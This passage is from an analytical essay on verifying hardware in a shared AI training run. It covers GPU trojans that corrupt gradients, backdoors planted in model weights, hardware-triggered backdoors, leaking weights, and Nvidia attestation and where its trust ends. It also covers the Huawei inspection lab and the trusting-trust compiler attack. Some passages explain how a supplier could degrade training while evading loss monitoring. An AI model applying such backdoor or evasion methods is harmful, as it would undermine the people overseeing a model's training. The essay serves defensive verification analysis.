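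This attacker had to know the starting model and which layers it would hold. In a joint run, the supplier's staff would know both, and could calculate a new change from each checkpoint. They would still need a way to get each change into the chips, and freezing the firmware and drivers during the run would remove the easiest one.

The many copies of the model in a large cluster offer another protection, which the experiment lacked. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes regularly computing a short fingerprint of the weights in each copy and checking that the fingerprints match. This check would catch a trojan that edited the weights in one group, but not one that falsified a group's gradient, because averaging gives every copy the same error. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) describes the same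 gap for ordinary faults.

Averaging makes it harder for a few altered chips to steer the model. In a cluster of 1,000 groups, a single group would have to add an error ten times as long as the average gradient to shift that average by one per cent of its length. An operator who recorded the length of every group's gradient could probably detect this. Training code usually caps the gradient's length only after averaging, which limits the size of the step but lets a very large false contribution set its direction. If the supplier had altered every chip, each group would need to add an error of only one per cent of the average's length, and no group would stand out.

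Any lasting change must end up in the saved weights, and both sides can keep copies of those. This gives the counterpart more evidence to examine than the owner of the traffic-sign accelerator had, but a backdoor in the weights may be impossible to recognise. The 2022 paper *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* proves that, for some simple kinds of network, a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that no practical test can detect. A trainer can even do this while following the agreed procedure exactly, by choosing the random numbers. In a joint run, the two sides could rule out this method by generating the random numbers together instead of leaving it to one side's chips.

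Testing a checkpoint on other hardware can mislead, because different chips round numbers slightly differently. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) edited image-recognition models so that a chosen picture got one label on one type of Nvidia GPU and a different label on another. This worked in over 94 per cent of attempts for almost every pair of GPUs, and the edited models kept a median of 99.8 per cent of their original performance. The chips had not been tampered with, and the attacker had to edit the finished model. Still, a counterpart who tested the model only on its own chips could miss behaviour that appeared on the supplier's.

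### Leaking the weights

Trojans in GPUs could extract information, according to *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025). In the survey's example of someone copying an entire model, however, the attacker used no trojan, only physical access to the machine, and recorded the unencrypted traffic between the computer and its GPU. The host of a shared cluster would have the same access. Encrypting this traffic would protect it from the host but not from the accelerator, which must decrypt the data to use it.

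A trojan that leaks the weights from a cluster remains theoretical, and the size of the model would make the leak slow. A trillion weights of one byte each come to eight trillion bits, which a hidden channel carrying 1,000 bits a second would need about 250 years to leak. The same channel could leak a 256-bit encryption key in about a quarter of a second. With that key, a supplier that had copied an encrypted checkpoint by other means could decrypt it.

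### Spoiling the run

A supplier might want the joint model to turn out badly, for example because it was training a better one in private. *FINN-Tro* (2026) showed that hardware can degrade a finished model. Its trojan, which ran on a real circuit board, lowered a model's accuracy by tampering with the model's last layer, and it passed unnoticed through the design process. Counters triggered it, so it needed no special input.

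There is also evidence from training, though not from trojans. *SENTINEL* (2026) describes experiments in which dishonest participants disrupted shared training, and a monitoring system caught them with a score above 90 per cent on a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms. Defective chips do similar damage by accident. For *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), Ma, Pei and colleagues trained models on faulty machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn from service. According to a summary by Altenbernd and colleagues, the faults altered gradients and weights without warning and pushed the models towards different solutions.

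### Silent data corruption

These unannounced wrong answers are called silent data corruption, and they interrupted Meta's Llama 3 training. Manufacturing defects and ageing are common causes. Memory chips usually store extra bits for detecting and repairing errors, but these bits protect stored data and don't detect a processor's calculation errors.

Operators of large training runs have published a few rates:

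| Operator and run | What it reported | About how often |
|---|---|---|
| Google, Gemini models, 2023 | Its own estimate | Every one to two weeks |
| Meta, 16,000 GPUs, 2024 | 6 of 419 interruptions in 54 days | Every nine days |
| Meta, 32,000 GPUs, 2026 | 37 interruptions, 5.5 per cent of the total | Every two days |

The last row comes from Meta's *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026). Its frequency is estimated from Meta's overall rate of 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day, assuming eight GPUs per server. The 37 include other numerical errors, so silent corruption alone was probably rarer. Meta (2025) puts the rate at about one fault per thousand devices.

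These figures count only the errors that operators noticed. Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, a study by Nvidia and two universities, simulated permanent defects in a data-centre GPU and found that only 1.01 per cent of the silent errors produced infinities or invalid numbers, the easiest kind to spot. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, injected errors into two small language models. Errors in the part of the network that decides which earlier words to attend to hardly changed the loss, the measure of prediction error that engineers watch, when they occurred, but they did more lasting damage than errors elsewhere that made the loss jump briefly. A supplier who wanted to spoil a run quietly could choose errors that do lasting damage with little immediate change in the loss.

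ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, has published the fullest account of how an operator finds such faults. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes 23 defective GPUs from the company's training cluster. Ten failed numerical checks during tests, and 13 were found after training crashed or the loss became abnormal. Standard stress tests missed more than 60 per cent of the defective GPUs, because many went wrong only on particular data. When engineers repeated the calculation that had exposed a fault, some GPUs failed every time and others as rarely as once in 100 million attempts.

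When something looks wrong, ByteDance's system splits the cluster in half and gives both halves the same data. It compares fingerprints of the results at several points in the model, which narrows the fault to a small group of GPUs. It then repeats the step on a healthy group and looks for the first calculation that differs. This requires removing every source of randomness, so that healthy GPUs give results identical to the last bit. ByteDance has dealt with 40 incidents this way. It has also tested a system that looks for errors while training continues. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes that system, drawing on 35 million GPU hours.

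The weakness for a counterpart is again that GPUs with the same trojan would all give the same wrong answer. Comparing their results with those from another maker's chips could avoid this. Testing the GPUs on delivery wouldn't help much, because only a quarter of ByteDance's faults appeared in tests before the GPUs entered service, and 40 per cent appeared about a year afterwards.

### Fault or sabotage

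Engineers cannot tell from a wrong result alone whether a worn circuit or a trojan produced it. ByteDance's engineers had trouble even telling hardware faults from mistakes in their own code, and sometimes spent weeks looking for a software bug that did not exist. In one case they started training ten times from the same checkpoint, and the loss jumped in six of the runs, at different points. They eventually traced the problem to a defective GPU.

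Ordinary faults are also common enough to hide a few trojans. At Meta's rate of one fault per thousand devices, a cluster of 100,000 accelerators would contain about 100 faulty ones. If the supplier had altered ten more, and they failed in the same way, a faulty chip picked at random would have about a 9 per cent chance of containing a trojan. If the counterpart had initially put the chance of any sabotage at one in ten, it should put the chance for that chip at about 1 per cent, which is too low to justify accusing a rival government.

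The supplier also knows the most about why its chips fail. ByteDance got its explanation for the ageing faults, that heavy use gradually changes the electrical resistance of the circuits, from the vendor's analysis. In a joint run, the counterpart would be asking the supplier it suspects for that analysis. Amgain and colleagues expect a trojan that fires only under rare conditions to look like a random glitch, so the victim would be trying to disprove an innocent explanation.

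Wear affects chips differently, so two chips that gave the same wrong answer to the same rare input would point to a flaw in the design. That flaw could still be an honest mistake. In 1994, Intel discovered that its Pentium processors gave wrong answers to certain divisions because a table in the chip was missing some entries, and every chip of the affected versions had the same flaw. Stronger evidence of sabotage would be an error that served a purpose, such as one that occurred only when the training data contained a certain meaningless phrase and always pushed the weights the same way. To find such an error, the counterpart would need to have kept the inputs and intermediate results from the step that went wrong.

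The two sides could avoid the question of blame by agreeing in advance what to do after any wrong result. ByteDance already resumes training within an hour of isolating the faulty group, before anyone knows what went wrong. A joint run could do the same and return to a checkpoint from before the error. That is hard if the error is rare. Zheng and colleagues estimate that a GPU that visibly disturbs training once in 10,000 steps can contaminate ten or more checkpoints before anyone notices.

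The agreement could also let the counterpart take apart every chip that gave a wrong result. Each use of a trojan would then risk its discovery, which could deter a supplier even if nobody could prove intent from the error alone. An honest supplier would have reason to object, since at Meta's rate it would hand over about 100 chips from a cluster of 100,000, and a counterpart who wanted to study the design could fake a fault to get one.

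## How Nvidia's GPUs prove what firmware they run

Firmware gives a supplier an easier way into a shared cluster than a hidden circuit does. An Nvidia GPU contains several small control processors that start the chip, manage its memory and schedule its work. Nvidia can change their firmware with an update years after the chip is made. The update needs no new masks and would not be visible under a microscope. The two sides could agree to freeze the firmware during the run, but the counterpart would then need a way to check which firmware each GPU was running.

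Remote attestation lets a distant party check what firmware a GPU started with. The GPU lists its firmware and settings at startup and signs the list with a secret key that no other device should hold. The distant party checks the signature and compares the list with approved values. Nvidia offers this as part of confidential computing, which runs code and holds data in a hardware-protected area to keep the machine's operator from reading or altering them. The H100, the main data-centre chip of Nvidia's Hopper generation, was its first GPU to support confidential computing. The intended customer is a firm that rents GPUs in someone else's data centre and doesn't fully trust the people who run it.

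The fullest independent account of the system is *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), a study by IBM Research and Ohio State University presented at the MLSys conference in 2026. The researchers had to work out much of the design from the outside because Nvidia keeps most of it secret.

### The attacker Nvidia had in mind

An H100 cannot protect a program by itself, because the program starts on the server's CPU. That CPU must be an AMD or Intel model that can create a confidential virtual machine, which is a simulated computer whose memory the CPU encrypts with a key that the host's operating system never receives. The GPU then connects to the virtual machine, and the two exchange encrypted data.

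Nvidia's threat model, its list of what an attacker might do, assumes an attacker who is powerful in some ways. The attacker may control the server's operating system and boot software, watch and alter the traffic between the CPU and the GPU, load different firmware onto the card, or unplug the GPU and attach it to another virtual machine. The system should keep the customer's data secret and intact despite all of this.

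The threat model does not cover availability, so whoever controls the host can stop the machine at any time. It also excludes sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip's package to read the wires or memory inside. Data in the GPU's own memory is unencrypted, so it is safe only as long as nobody can reach it. Gu and colleagues consider such an attack difficult and likely to ruin the chip. Those obstacles would deter a thief with one GPU more than a state with thousands.

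In October 2025, academics with physical access to servers obtained keys that let unprotected GPU work pass attestation. The vendors responded that their products are not designed to withstand physical attacks of this kind. That limit may be reasonable for a firm renting GPUs from a large cloud company. But the host of a shared cluster would be a state with its own laboratories and months of access, so the agreement would have to require guards, cameras and seals to make up for the missing protection.

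The GPU's protection also depends on the CPU's. The virtual machine holds the data before the GPU receives it and has full authority to configure the GPU, so an attacker who breaks into the virtual machine has defeated both protections. Researchers have found a series of flaws in AMD's and Intel's CPU protections in recent years, and both firms have issued fixes.

Nvidia doesn't appear on the list of attackers, and nor do AMD and Intel.

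### From a fused key to a signed report

The factory burns a different secret key into fuses inside each GPU, and nobody can change it afterwards. Anyone can use the matching public key to check signatures made with the secret key, and Nvidia signs a certificate stating that the public key belongs to a genuine GPU. The secret key is the root of trust, meaning that every later check depends on it. Nvidia said in *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* (July 2026) that the GPU never exposes this key to software, firmware or the host.

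When the server starts, the GPU goes through a secure boot, in which each control processor checks the next one's firmware before letting it run. The first, the Foundation Security Processor, starts with instructions built into the chip's read-only memory, which check Nvidia's signature on the rest of its firmware. On some boards, a separate security chip made by Microchip, another American firm, independently checks the same firmware. The Foundation Security Processor then checks the firmware for the GPU System Processor, which manages the GPU. That firmware comes in a file bundled with the driver, which can leave it in ordinary unprotected memory because the GPU would reject an altered copy.

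A third control processor, the Secure Processor, decrypts incoming data and wipes the GPU's memory after use. According to an Nvidia engineer's post on a company forum, the GPU System Processor starts it, but Gu and colleagues could not observe this because it happens inside the chip. Nvidia has authenticated its data-centre GPUs' firmware in some form since the V100 of 2017. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, a company white paper (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), states that the hardware also blocks changes to the firmware from when it loads until the next reset.

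The GPU and the virtual machine next set up an encrypted session. Nvidia's driver, running inside the virtual machine, exchanges messages with the GPU System Processor until both hold the same secret, and they derive 44 keys from it. Thirty-two of these protect bulk copies of data, and the rest protect commands, error messages and the wiping of memory. Data travelling to the GPU goes through a shared area of memory that the host can read. The sender encrypts or signs the data before putting it there, and the receiver decrypts or verifies it. The GPU also raises a firewall that blocks the host from most of the GPU's control settings and from the protected part of the GPU's memory.

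To sign its report, the GPU first computes a hash of its firmware, a short string that would be completely different if anyone altered the file. It combines this hash with its fused secret to derive a second key, the attestation key, and signs the report with that key. A GPU that started with different firmware would derive a different key. The report contains 64 records, each with the hash of one piece of firmware or one setting, and lists the driver and firmware versions.

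A verifier program inside the virtual machine checks the report in this order:

1. It collects a chain of five certificates that links the attestation key to the GPU's fused key, and the fused key to Nvidia's own root certificate. It replaces the copy of the root certificate that came with the driver with one it already held, in case someone has tampered with the driver.
2. It asks an online Nvidia service whether Nvidia has revoked any of the certificates.
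3. It requests the report and checks the signature.
4. It downloads files from another Nvidia service that list the correct hashes for that version of the driver and firmware, and checks Nvidia's signature on those files too.
5. It compares the records in the report with the lists. One mismatch is enough to fail the GPU.

If everything matches, the user can mark the GPU as ready and send it secrets, such as the key that decrypts a model. Nvidia also offers to run the comparison on its own servers. Attestation usually happens once, at startup. In a run lasting months, the parties would probably want to repeat it whenever a GPU restarted, which happens every day in big clusters.

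### Taking apart a closed system

Gu and colleagues had Nvidia's public documents, the parts of its software that it publishes, and a server with two AMD processors and eight H100s. A counterpart would have similar access if it hosted the cluster and the supplier refused to share anything more.

Nvidia publishes the source code of part of its driver and of the tools that check attestation reports. The researchers altered the driver to log every message to and from the GPU. The CUDA libraries, which training code uses to run work on the GPU, are closed, but they rely on OpenSSL, a common open-source library, for encryption. The researchers substituted a version of OpenSSL that recorded each request, so they could see which keys CUDA used but not what it was doing with them. The firmware and the chip itself were closed to them. They read Nvidia's patents for clues and found these more detailed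 than the white papers but hard to interpret, because lawyers write patents to cover as many designs as possible.

It remained unclear which processor produces the attestation report. It is the Foundation Security Processor according to an Nvidia conference talk, but the Secure Processor according to the patents. Gu and colleagues thought the evidence favoured the Secure Processor and supposed that Nvidia had moved the job from one to the other. They argued that this makes no difference to security, since the customer has to trust both processors anyway.

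To test the firewall, the researchers wrote a program that acted as a hostile host and tried to read all of the roughly 4.2 million positions in the GPU's control space. In normal mode, 7.94 per cent returned a value. With confidential computing on, only 1,042 (0.02 per cent) did, and nearly all the others returned zero. Nvidia has not published what those 1,042 positions are for, and the researchers called on the company to explain why they need to stay readable.

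They then followed data along six routes between the virtual machine and the GPU:

| Route | What Gu and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| Commands to the GPU System Processor | Commands encrypted; bookkeeping around them readable, and a host could alter it to reorder, repeat or drop commands |
| Memory copies through the same processor | Contents encrypted; large copies take longer, which hints at their size |
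| Reports of memory errors | Contents encrypted; a host can see that an error has occurred |
| Memory that the CPU and GPU share | Mostly encrypted; some control data exposed at start-up, though signatures should stop false commands |
| Wiping of GPU memory | Commands signed but readable; a host could tamper with the signal that wiping has finished |
| CUDA: data, weights and GPU programs | Unknown, because the software is closed |

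The confirmed leaks reveal patterns of activity, and a few might let a host disrupt the GPU's work. None exposed training data or weights, but the researchers couldn't inspect the CUDA route, which carries nearly everything of value in a training run. They reported all their findings to Nvidia's product security team and recommended encrypting the exposed bookkeeping data and disguising the timing.

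### Where the trust ends up

Attestation shows that a GPU with a key certified by Nvidia started with firmware signed by Nvidia. Against a dishonest host this is good evidence, because the host has neither the GPU's secret key nor Nvidia's signing key. Against Nvidia, or a government that can give Nvidia orders, it is worth much less. Almost everything in the check comes from the company under suspicion:

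| What the check depends on | Who controls it |
|---|---|
| The secret key in the GPU | Nvidia and the factories it hires |
| The first instructions the GPU runs | Nvidia |
| The firmware and the signature on it | Nvidia |
| The certificates and the list of revoked ones | Nvidia |
| The list of correct hashes | Nvidia |
| The confidential virtual machine | AMD or Intel |
| The program that compares the hashes | Anyone, since Nvidia publishes the source code and others can write their own |

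If Nvidia cheated, a counterpart could carry out every step of the check correctly and still get the wrong answer. Nvidia could sign firmware with a hidden off switch, the sort of risk China's internet regulator has asked it to explain. It would list that firmware's hash as correct, and every GPU running it would pass. Nvidia could also certify a key that was not inside any GPU, and a program holding that key could produce valid reports for a chip that didn't exist. Or the first instructions in the silicon could measure a clean copy of the firmware and start a different one. Gu and colleagues reported no sign of any of this, but they were not looking for it, because their study accepts Nvidia's threat model.

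Nertney and Mandakolathur write in their white paper that secure boot ensures that a GPU "will always run only authenticated and uncorrupted firmware". Here "authenticated" means signed by Nvidia, and the signature doesn't show what the firmware does.

How much attestation helps depends on who hosts the cluster. If the counterpart hosts it, the supplier benefits most, because it can check remotely that its rival hasn't loaded altered firmware to get access to the weights. If a third state hosts it, attestation protects both sides from the host, though it protects the counterpart only as far as the counterpart can trust Nvidia. If the supplier hosts it, the counterpart gains least, because the host and the manufacturer answer to the same government.

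Even then the counterpart gains something. A report costs almost nothing, so inspectors can demand one from each of the 100,000 accelerators, but they could afford to dismantle only a few hundred. If every report matches the values that Nvidia gives all its customers, a backdoor in the cluster's firmware would have to be in everyone else's too, unless the chips misreported what they had loaded. Exposure would therefore do more damage to whoever planted the backdoor, as it would with a trojan in chips sold to ordinary customers.

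Signatures also make it harder for Nvidia to deny responsibility for a backdoor. The firmware for the GPU System Processor comes as a file, so a counterpart could keep every version and study it for years. If the counterpart found a backdoor in a signed version, Nvidia could not claim that a third party had planted it, though it could still call it a bug. If signed copies doubled the inspectors' chance of persuading others that a flaw was deliberate, their overall chance of exposing the supplier in the earlier example would rise from 15 to 30 per cent, above the 20 per cent needed to deter a supplier whose loss would be four times its gain.

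If the parties required every GPU to pass Nvidia's online revocation check before joining the run, Nvidia could stop GPUs from rejoining after a restart by revoking their certificates or switching off the service. The run would then shrink steadily. The parties could avoid this by saving the certificates and lists at the start and agreeing to rely on those copies, but they would then miss any genuine warning that a key had leaked.

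Baker and colleagues' proposal to let the verifier approve firmware instead of the manufacturer would change the most important rows of the table. Some boards already have a second device, such as the Microchip security chip, that examines firmware before the GPU starts, and a jointly approved checker might go there. Engineers have published open-source designs for such devices. The checker could refuse firmware that one side had not approved, but it could not detect whether the GPU went on to do something else.

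### From one GPU to eight

Gu and colleagues gave their virtual machine only one GPU, because confidential computing on their server did not yet support several at once. Training needs many GPUs, and within a server they exchange data over NVLink, Nvidia's own fast connection. For eight GPUs, the Hopper generation has a mode called Protected PCIe, which encrypts traffic between the CPU and the GPUs but not between GPUs. Nvidia left NVLink unencrypted for speed, and extended attestation to the switches that connect the GPUs. A host able to tap those connections could still read the intermediate results of training. The H200, which the US government allows some Chinese firms to buy, is a Hopper GPU.

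Blackwell, the next generation, eventually closed that gap. Nvidia (2025) listed the Blackwell B200 for only one GPU per virtual machine in its August release notes. By July 2026, Nvidia was offering confidential computing across up to eight Blackwell GPUs with encrypted NVLink. Its *Confidential AI Solutions* page describes the same protection across a full rack of 72 GPUs for Rubin, the generation after Blackwell.

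Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, posted in August 2026, measured what the protection costs. They work for Confidential.ai, a vendor of confidential computing, and so have a commercial interest in low figures, but they explain their method in detail. They ran the same jobs on the same server of eight B200s with protection on and off:

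| Job | Slowdown with protection on |
|---|---|
| Running a finished model, well-configured software | About 1 to 3 per cent |
| Running a finished model, unmodified software | 30 to 40 per cent |
| Training, 41-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs | 13 per cent |
| Training, 43-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on eight GPUs | 11 per cent |
| Training the first of these with lower-precision numbers | 24 per cent |

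The GPUs computed as fast as before. Training slowed because encrypting the traffic between them cut NVLink's speed by 11 to 18 per cent and made small messages take four times as long. Nvidia advertises up to 98 per cent of normal performance for running models, and its table for a 397-billion-parameter model on the newer B300 shows losses of 1 to 7.5 per cent. Nvidia gives no figures for training. Asad and Grunseid measured only the slowdown and did not test whether the protection works.

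A loss of 10 to 13 per cent would add about 9 to 12 days to a 90-day run. The parties could probably accept that, but Asad and Grunseid tested only one server, and a joint run would need many. Large clusters normally use GPUDirect RDMA, a feature that lets network cards read a GPU's memory directly, and confidential computing blocks it. Data sent to another server must then go through the CPUs at both ends, and the encrypted path between CPU and GPU was about 15 times slower than the normal one in their tests. In a large cluster, the all-reduce would use that path at every step. The loss for a run on thousands of GPUs is therefore unknown and could be far above 13 per cent. New standards for encrypting the connection directly in hardware should remove the detour once CPUs, GPUs, network cards and operating systems all support them. Linux added the first parts of that support in February 2026.

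Protecting the GPU from its host also limits what inspectors can see. In confidential mode, Nvidia disables its tools for timing and profiling work on the GPU because they could leak protected data, so inspectors could not use them to look for the odd behaviour of a trojan. The H100 does have a developer mode, but according to an ACM Queue article by Nvidia engineers, the attestation report shows when it is on, so a counterpart could tell if someone had left a GPU in that mode.

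### Recognising a chip without Nvidia's key

A counterpart that doubts Nvidia's keys may still want to check that a GPU is the same one it inspected last month. Manufacturing leaves small differences between chips of the same model, and software can measure some of them. Laor, Mehanna and colleagues (2022), in *DRAWNAPART*, showed that a website could tell apart computers with identical graphics hardware by giving the GPU short drawing tasks and timing its processing units. They were concerned that websites could use this to track people.

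In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) propose identifying data-centre chips by a physical fingerprint instead of a cryptographic key. Governments that restrict GPU exports want to know where the chips are. They can send a chip a message and time the reply, which limits how far away the chip can be because no signal travels faster than light. But an owner could move the real chip and leave another device to answer in its place. A cryptographic key in the chip would prevent this, unless someone with a good laboratory extracted it.

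In this test, a GPU's processing blocks repeatedly race to add one to a shared counter. The order in which they reach it varies slightly from chip to chip. The verifier sends a number, called a seed, that sets which threads race and how long each one waits, so a result from one seed can't be reused for another. Before a chip is sold, someone runs the test with many seeds and stores the results. Later the verifier picks one of those seeds, asks the GPU for the result and looks for the closest match among those stored.

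The experiment used 24 H200s rented online and ran the test 20 times on each, 10 times for each of two seeds. Eight of every 10 results served as stored examples, and the other two were matched against them to identify the GPU. A single result identified the right GPU 98.8 per cent of the time. Taking the better match of two results raised this to 100 per cent, with a margin of error extending down to 98.5 per cent.

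The sample of 24 chips contains only 276 pairs that the test might confuse, while a cluster of 100,000 contains about five billion. A verifier in a joint run would have an easier task than picking one chip out of the whole cluster, because it would know which GPU should be in each slot and would only need to compare the answer with that GPU's record. Tee and Happel have not yet established whether fingerprints stay the same as chips age, move or change temperature. The test's timing is also a weak way to locate a chip. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, so an owner who made it one per cent faster would gain 29 milliseconds, enough to hide a move of roughly 2,900 kilometres along optical fibre.

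Location matters less in a shared run, where both sides know where the building is. Inspectors would instead use the fingerprint to catch substitution. They could check that the 300 GPUs they were about to dismantle had come from the racks, and that nobody had replaced a GPU since they accepted it.

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) describes a program meant to let customers of cheap cloud services check what they have rented. It times how long each processing block takes to reach different parts of the GPU's memory. On an RTX 5090 running at full load for six hours, the typical variation was 0.09 clock cycles, or 0.025 per cent of the average time. The same measurements show the type of chip. For example, a B200 has two joined pieces of silicon, and memory attached to the far piece took 30 cycles longer to reach. Network timing from 169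 internet probes placed that B200 within 44 kilometres of the provider's claimed data centre and ruled out 11 false locations.

They also report telling two Blackwell chips apart with 100 per cent accuracy, but the chips were different products, an RTX 5090 and an RTX PRO 6000, with different numbers of processing blocks. They acknowledge that this doesn't show their method can separate two chips of the same model, and rely on earlier research for that. Tee and Happel's smaller claim about 24 H200s is therefore better evidence for a cluster of identical GPUs.

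Alpay and Alpay state that their method doesn't prove firmware integrity. A GPU with malicious firmware, or with a trojan that was there before the first measurement, would still have a valid fingerprint. Chips vary slightly, and the measurements can't distinguish manufacturing variation from a deliberate change. Both methods also require some trust in the supplier, because the test programs run through Nvidia's driver and firmware. A supplier who controlled both might be able to detect the test and return a stored answer. Many possible seeds make this harder for an ordinary owner, but Nvidia knows its own chips better than anyone and could have measured them in the factory.

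### AMD, Google and Huawei

Attestation is not unique to Nvidia. AMD advertises trusted firmware, hardware integrity checks and encrypted communication between GPUs for its Instinct MI350 accelerators, and VentureBeat describes AMD's Helios rack as an open-standards alternative to Nvidia's encrypted Rubin rack. Open standards let outsiders read how the parts should communicate, but the chips can still run closed firmware signed by AMD. AMD has gone further on its server CPUs, publishing source code in 2023 for the firmware behind its confidential virtual machines. A counterpart can read that code but cannot install its own version, because the chip accepts only firmware signed by AMD.

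Google has mostly kept its TPU accelerators in its own data centres and rented out access to them. In November 2025 it announced Private AI Compute, which runs its Gemini models on TPUs inside a protected environment for phone features. The phone uses remote attestation to check the servers before it sends any data. Google hired a security firm, NCC Group, to review the system. Because Google designs the accelerators, owns the data centres and operates the service, a user who distrusts it as a host gets little reassurance from it as a manufacturer.

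In 2024, Huawei researchers published Ascend-CC, a design for the company's Ascend accelerators. It encrypts the data, the model and the programs that run on the accelerator, and attests the task to the user. They tested it with Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 models and reported little loss of speed. Unlike Nvidia's system, it does not need a confidential virtual machine on the CPU, so a Chinese cluster could use it without relying on AMD or Intel. Ascend-CC was a research prototype, and the other side would have to find out which of its features Huawei's commercial chips include. An American inspector who checked an Ascend chip this way would be relying on Huawei's signature, as a Chinese inspector checking an H100 relies on Nvidia's.

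## Britain's inspection of Huawei's network equipment

Attestation can show which firmware a GPU has loaded, but someone has to inspect that firmware to learn what it does. Britain spent about ten years inspecting software from a foreign supplier, Huawei, with the company's cooperation. Huawei won work on a major upgrade of BT's telephone network in 2004 and went on to sell equipment to most of Britain's other large operators. In 2010 the government, worried about national security, agreed with Huawei to set up a laboratory where vetted staff would search the company's products for flaws.

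### Who ran the laboratory

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010. Huawei owned it, employed its staff and paid all its costs. But the staff had to pass the same security vetting as British intelligence officers, and their main duty was to meet the requirements of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. The managing director in 2015 had spent 40 years at GCHQ, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board 1st Annual Report 2015* (2015).

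In 2013 Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee questioned whether a Huawei-owned laboratory could be independent of the company, and recommended that GCHQ employ the staff. Kim Darroch, the National Security Adviser, disagreed in the UK Government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013). He argued that the inspectors, as Huawei employees, could see all the company's equipment and code and talk to its designers. For outsiders, the non-disclosure agreements between Huawei and hundreds of its suppliers would have been an obstacle. Darroch recommended instead that GCHQ lead the appointment of senior staff and chair a board to oversee the laboratory.

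The Oversight Board began work in 2014, with a senior GCHQ official as chair and a Huawei executive as deputy chair. The other members came from government departments, telecoms operators and Huawei. GCHQ had the final say in any disagreement, but the members agreed unanimously on the reports of 2015 and 2018 to 2021, so Huawei's executives endorsed the criticisms in them. Ernst & Young audited the laboratory's independence from Huawei's headquarters every year and raised no major concerns, but did not assess its technical work.

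The laboratory had about 40 staff at its largest and tried to examine every relevant product at least once every two years. The inspectors tested some products alone and others in a copy of an operator's network. They sent their findings to the government, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time. If a flaw was nationally significant, they could delay giving Huawei the details while Britain protected itself, as they did in 2019.

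In 2015 the Board advised the government that the laboratory had met its obligations to provide assurance that the risks from Huawei's equipment "have been sufficiently mitigated". It reached the same conclusion in its 2016 and 2017 reports.

### Matching the source code to the equipment

Reading source code is useful only if the equipment runs software built from that code. Network equipment runs a binary, the machine instructions that a compiler produces from the source. A dishonest supplier could show inspectors clean source code and ship a binary built from a different version.

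Inspectors can check for this by compiling the source code themselves and comparing the result with the binary in the equipment. The British called a successful match binary equivalence. The two files can differ, because a build may record details such as when it ran, but the inspectors must be able to explain every difference. Engineers call a build reproducible if anyone with the same source code and tools gets the same binary.

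The laboratory first tried this in 2011 and failed because it didn't have all the code. Huawei's staff in China had extracted only the parts for features that British operators had bought, according to the Board's *Annual Report 2020*. Huawei did not commit to providing the full code and the tools to build it until December 2016. It redelivered everything by the end of 2017, three months early, and every new package contained more code than the one it replaced.

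For about six years, then, the inspectors had been reading incomplete source code, and the Board gave its three favourable verdicts during that period. The Board didn't accuse Huawei of hiding anything. But Huawei could have hidden a backdoor by leaving it out during the extraction, and the inspectors could not have ruled this out by reading the code they had.

Having all the code wasn't enough either. The British asked Huawei to analyse four products from different parts of its range, and the company could not reproduce its own builds of any of them. According to the Board's *Annual Report 2018*, Huawei and the laboratory could rebuild one, a piece of broadband equipment, after much joint work. No operator could install the new version, because it depended on other software that British networks didn't have.

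The Board's *Annual Report 2019* traced the problem to the way Huawei built its software. Huawei's build computers still held code and files from earlier builds. Some compilers were long out of support, and some were non-deterministic, so they could turn the same source code into different binaries. The laboratory had listed many of these problems in 2016, but Huawei had rejected its findings. By 2019 the inspectors thought it better for Huawei to redesign the whole process than for them to keep trying to match its binaries one at a time.

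| Year of the work | Products evaluated | Rebuilding Huawei's software from source |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 27 | One product of the four attempted |
| 2018 | 39 | No more confirmed |
| 2019 | 42 | Eight builds |
| 2020 | 24 | Eight builds |

The pandemic reduced the number of evaluations in 2020. Huawei promised reproducible builds for every network product it sold to British operators from December 2020. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that dealt with Huawei, had doubted that this would last, because Huawei was producing matching builds as a special project for Britain rather than as part of its normal process.

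### Trusting the compiler

Even a perfect match proves less than it seems to, because the inspectors have to trust the compiler. Ken Thompson explained why in his 1984 lecture on accepting the Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize. His example was the program that checks passwords when someone logs in to a computer. An attacker who can alter the compiler proceeds as follows:

1. Add a rule to the compiler's source code so that, whenever it compiles the login program, it also accepts a secret password known to the attacker.
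2. Add another rule so that, whenever it compiles a new copy of itself, it inserts both rules into the copy.
3. Compile this altered source code once, install the result as the standard compiler, and delete both rules from the source code.

Nobody can now find the backdoor by reading source code, because the source code of both the login program and the compiler is clean. Every new compiler built with the old one still inherits both rules. Thompson added that an attacker could do the same at lower levels, down to the instructions built into the hardware, where the backdoor would be harder to find.

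Huawei supplied the laboratory with its build tools as well as its source code. If one of the compilers had been designed to insert a backdoor, the inspectors would have compiled clean source code into a binary containing that backdoor. The binary would have matched the one in Britain's networks, because the same compiler had produced both.

David Wheeler, an American computer scientist, published an answer in 2005 and developed it in his doctoral thesis in 2009. It uses a second compiler, from a different source, to check the suspect one. Let s be the source code of the suspect compiler, A its binary, and T the second compiler. The inspectors make two builds:

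X = T(s), the suspect compiler's source code compiled with the second compiler

Y = X(s), the same source code compiled again with X

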